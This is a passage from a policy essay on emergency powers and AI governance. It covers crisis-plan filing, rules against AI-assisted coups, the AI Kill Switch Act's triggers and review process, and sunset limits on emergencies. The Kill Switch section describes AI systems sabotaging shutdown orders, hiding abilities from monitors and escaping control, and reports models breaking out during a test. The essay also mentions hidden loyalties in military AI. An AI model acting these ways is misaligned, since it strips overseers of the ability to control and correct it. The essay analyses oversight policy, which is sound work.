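*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes that AI companies, government agencies and operators of essential services file their crisis plans in advance with a public authority. Each plan would state what event would trigger it, what the organisation would do and what resources it had set aside. If legislators could also read the government's plans, officials would find it harder to surprise them with a prepared text. But detailed plans could help an attacker, so Mengesha would restrict access to them. Companies may resist filing plans because vague commitments leave them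 more room to negotiate.

### AI in government and in the legislature

Forethought recommends setting rules for government AI before the systems are capable enough to help with a coup. It says the systems should follow the law and not serve a party's interests, and no single person should control enough military AI to seize power. Armed forces should also buy from several companies, so that a hidden loyalty in one company's system doesn't affect all their AI systems.

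Developers could train their models to follow these rules, and purchase contracts could require them to do so. A government cannot rewrite such a contract on its own, though it might use emergency powers to pressure the company. A legislature could let officials deploy only AI systems that passed independent tests before the crisis. It could also require officials to keep activity logs that the executive cannot delete, and to remove the systems when the emergency ends.

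"Follow the law" is a difficult instruction to apply in the situations that matter most. In South Korea, more than three hours passed between the Assembly's vote to end martial law and the cabinet's decision to lift it. Soldiers could hesitate during that time, but an AI system would need a rule specifying whose order to obey. Forethought acknowledges that it is unclear how AI should interpret a law when parties make contradictory claims. It also warns that very cautious rules could make the systems less useful and give leaders an excuse to remove them.

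Forethought still expects imperfect rules to help, because many leaders would try to seize power only if an easy opportunity appeared.

It also recommends that AI that is good at planning and strategy be available to the legislature and outside auditors, as well as the executive. For this to work in a ten-day window, legislators would need contracts, trained staff and security clearances beforehand. They would also need legal access to the government's evidence, since a model cannot analyse documents that officials withhold. Courts would need the same, although judges can act only once somebody brings a case.

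Congress could also lose this capacity again. It set up the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 for independent technical advice, then closed it in 1995 to save money.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. It would make large AI companies keep the ability to shut down their systems and would let the government order a shutdown. A supporter quoted by Lieu's office said that no existing law guarantees that companies can shut a system down when it escapes human control.

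#### Triggers and orders

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to a system if its developer used computing power worth more than $100 million, offers the system to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The secretary of homeland security could change these definitions every year by regulation.

The secretary could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

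- The AI sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- It hides its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown system.
- It escapes control, which includes pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the second requires any harm. This avoids the weakness that Gomez and colleagues found in SB 53, but it gives the secretary wide discretion, because AI systems often do minor things that nobody intended. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. It could block particular accounts, cut off all users or shut the system down. According to Anadolu Agency, the company would carry out the order itself, since the bill would not give officials direct access to its servers.

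#### Review

A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. The secretary would then have five days to answer, and no answer would count as a refusal. The company could wait a week for a decision from the same official who had issued the order. If it disobeyed for that week, it could be fined up to $140 million after a hearing.

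The company could also ask a federal appeals court to review the order. It would have to file within 60 days, but the bill sets no deadline for a ruling. The secretary would have to report each order to Congress, although Congress would not vote on it. An order would have no expiry date and require no independent finding. The secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, but both also work for the president.

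#### Would it have applied to the Hugging Face attack?

The bill probably would not cover the attack that prompted it. OpenAI's models broke out during a test, and the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", in which developers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour. Broadband Breakfast adds that the bill covers systems that companies offer to others, and that OpenAI had not released one of the models. A government lawyer could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and that the environment was no longer controlled once the models had escaped, so a court would have to decide.

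#### Does it limit emergency discretion or add to it?

On balance, the bipartisan bill requiring an AI kill switch would add to the government's discretion in a crisis. It would set some limits, including named triggers, a duty to act proportionately and a route to court, but it would leave the government's older powers in place. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to temporarily block access to new Anthropic models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). If the bill passed, a government could choose whichever power had fewer conditions.

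The new power to shut down AI models would help against an AI system that had escaped control. It could also help a president who wanted an AI advantage over his opponents. After a minor incident, his homeland security secretary could shut down a model that legislators and journalists relied on, while the government kept using others. A court might find the order disproportionate, but perhaps not before legislators had voted on how to respond to the crisis. A single order would do legislators less harm if they had access to several companies' models.

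Congress could bring the bill closer to the rules above by making an order lapse after 14 days unless independent experts confirmed the incident, and by requiring a vote for longer shutdowns. The FRONTIER Act raises similar questions because it would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", so the secretary could act on a prediction before any incident had happened.

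The Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. If it does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, Lieu will have to reintroduce it. His position will be stronger then, because House Democrats elected him to their fourth-highest post on 18 November.

### Would the rules have delayed a response that people needed?

Pennsylvania's first weeks of the pandemic are a good test of a 21-day limit, because the state later adopted one. Governor Tom Wolf declared an emergency on 6 March 2020, when the state had two presumed cases. He ordered schools to close on 13 March and most businesses on 19 March. By 27 March the state had confirmed about 2,200 cases, though part of the increase came from more testing. Acting quickly mattered, because if infections double every three days, a week's delay leads to about five times as many infections.

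A trigger that required deaths or widespread illness would have stopped Wolf from acting on 6 March, but one that required an independent finding would not have, because the World Health Organization had declared an international emergency in January.

The 21-day limit would have required a vote by 27 March. Legislators could have held one, because on 25 March they passed a law postponing the state's primary election, with many members voting remotely. They would probably have extended the emergency, since the danger was growing quickly.

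The next vote, due in mid-April, would have been much harder for Wolf. By then the Republican legislature wanted more businesses to reopen and passed a bill to allow it, which he vetoed. The legislature might have refused another extension or made him accept a compromise. A list of powers that excluded business closures, like the one Texas adopted later, would have affected his response even sooner.

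A short expiry would not have slowed the first response here, which supports Frazier's answer to the speed objection. It would have given the governor's opponents a say after about six weeks, while the disease was still spreading. Whether that is a safeguard or a danger depends on whether one trusts the governor's judgement or the opponents' more. An AI-driven cyberattack could do its damage within hours, so officials who had to wait for even a quick independent finding might act too late. A law could let them act first and require the finding within, say, three days.

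### Would the rules hold in a severe crisis?

Posner and Vermeule argue that legislatures have little choice but to delegate in a severe crisis, and they doubt that legal limits hold when the danger seems great enough. One reason to agree is that a legislature can repeal its own rules. A statute that limits emergency declarations does not stop Congress from passing a new emergency statute, which it has done within days. Rules made in advance therefore limit standing emergency powers much better than they limit new laws. A constitutional limit like Pennsylvania's is harder to remove quickly.

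The National Emergencies Act also supports their view. The act requires each chamber of Congress to meet every six months to consider whether an emergency should end, and for decades Congress almost never did so. But that rule relied on legislators to do something unpleasant, whereas an expiry date takes effect if they do nothing, so it needs less political courage.

South Korea's rule held while soldiers were inside the parliament building, but only because the army did not stop members from voting. Some scholars who want courts to accept certain emergency measures also say that law alone is not enough. On the law blog Notice & Comment, Chachko and Linos limit their proposal to stable democracies where courts actively review such measures and sunset clauses end them.

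These rules also have to pass, and presidents and their parties seldom want to limit themselves. Schmidt reports that the ARTICLE ONE Act cleared committees in both chambers with only one vote against in December 2024, shortly before Trump returned to office, but nobody reintroduced it in the next Congress. Forethought argues that even powerful people have a reason to support safeguards while they don't know who will be in a position to seize power. Congress could use that uncertainty by passing limits before the 2028 presidential election that take effect only after it, since neither party can yet be sure whose president they will bind.
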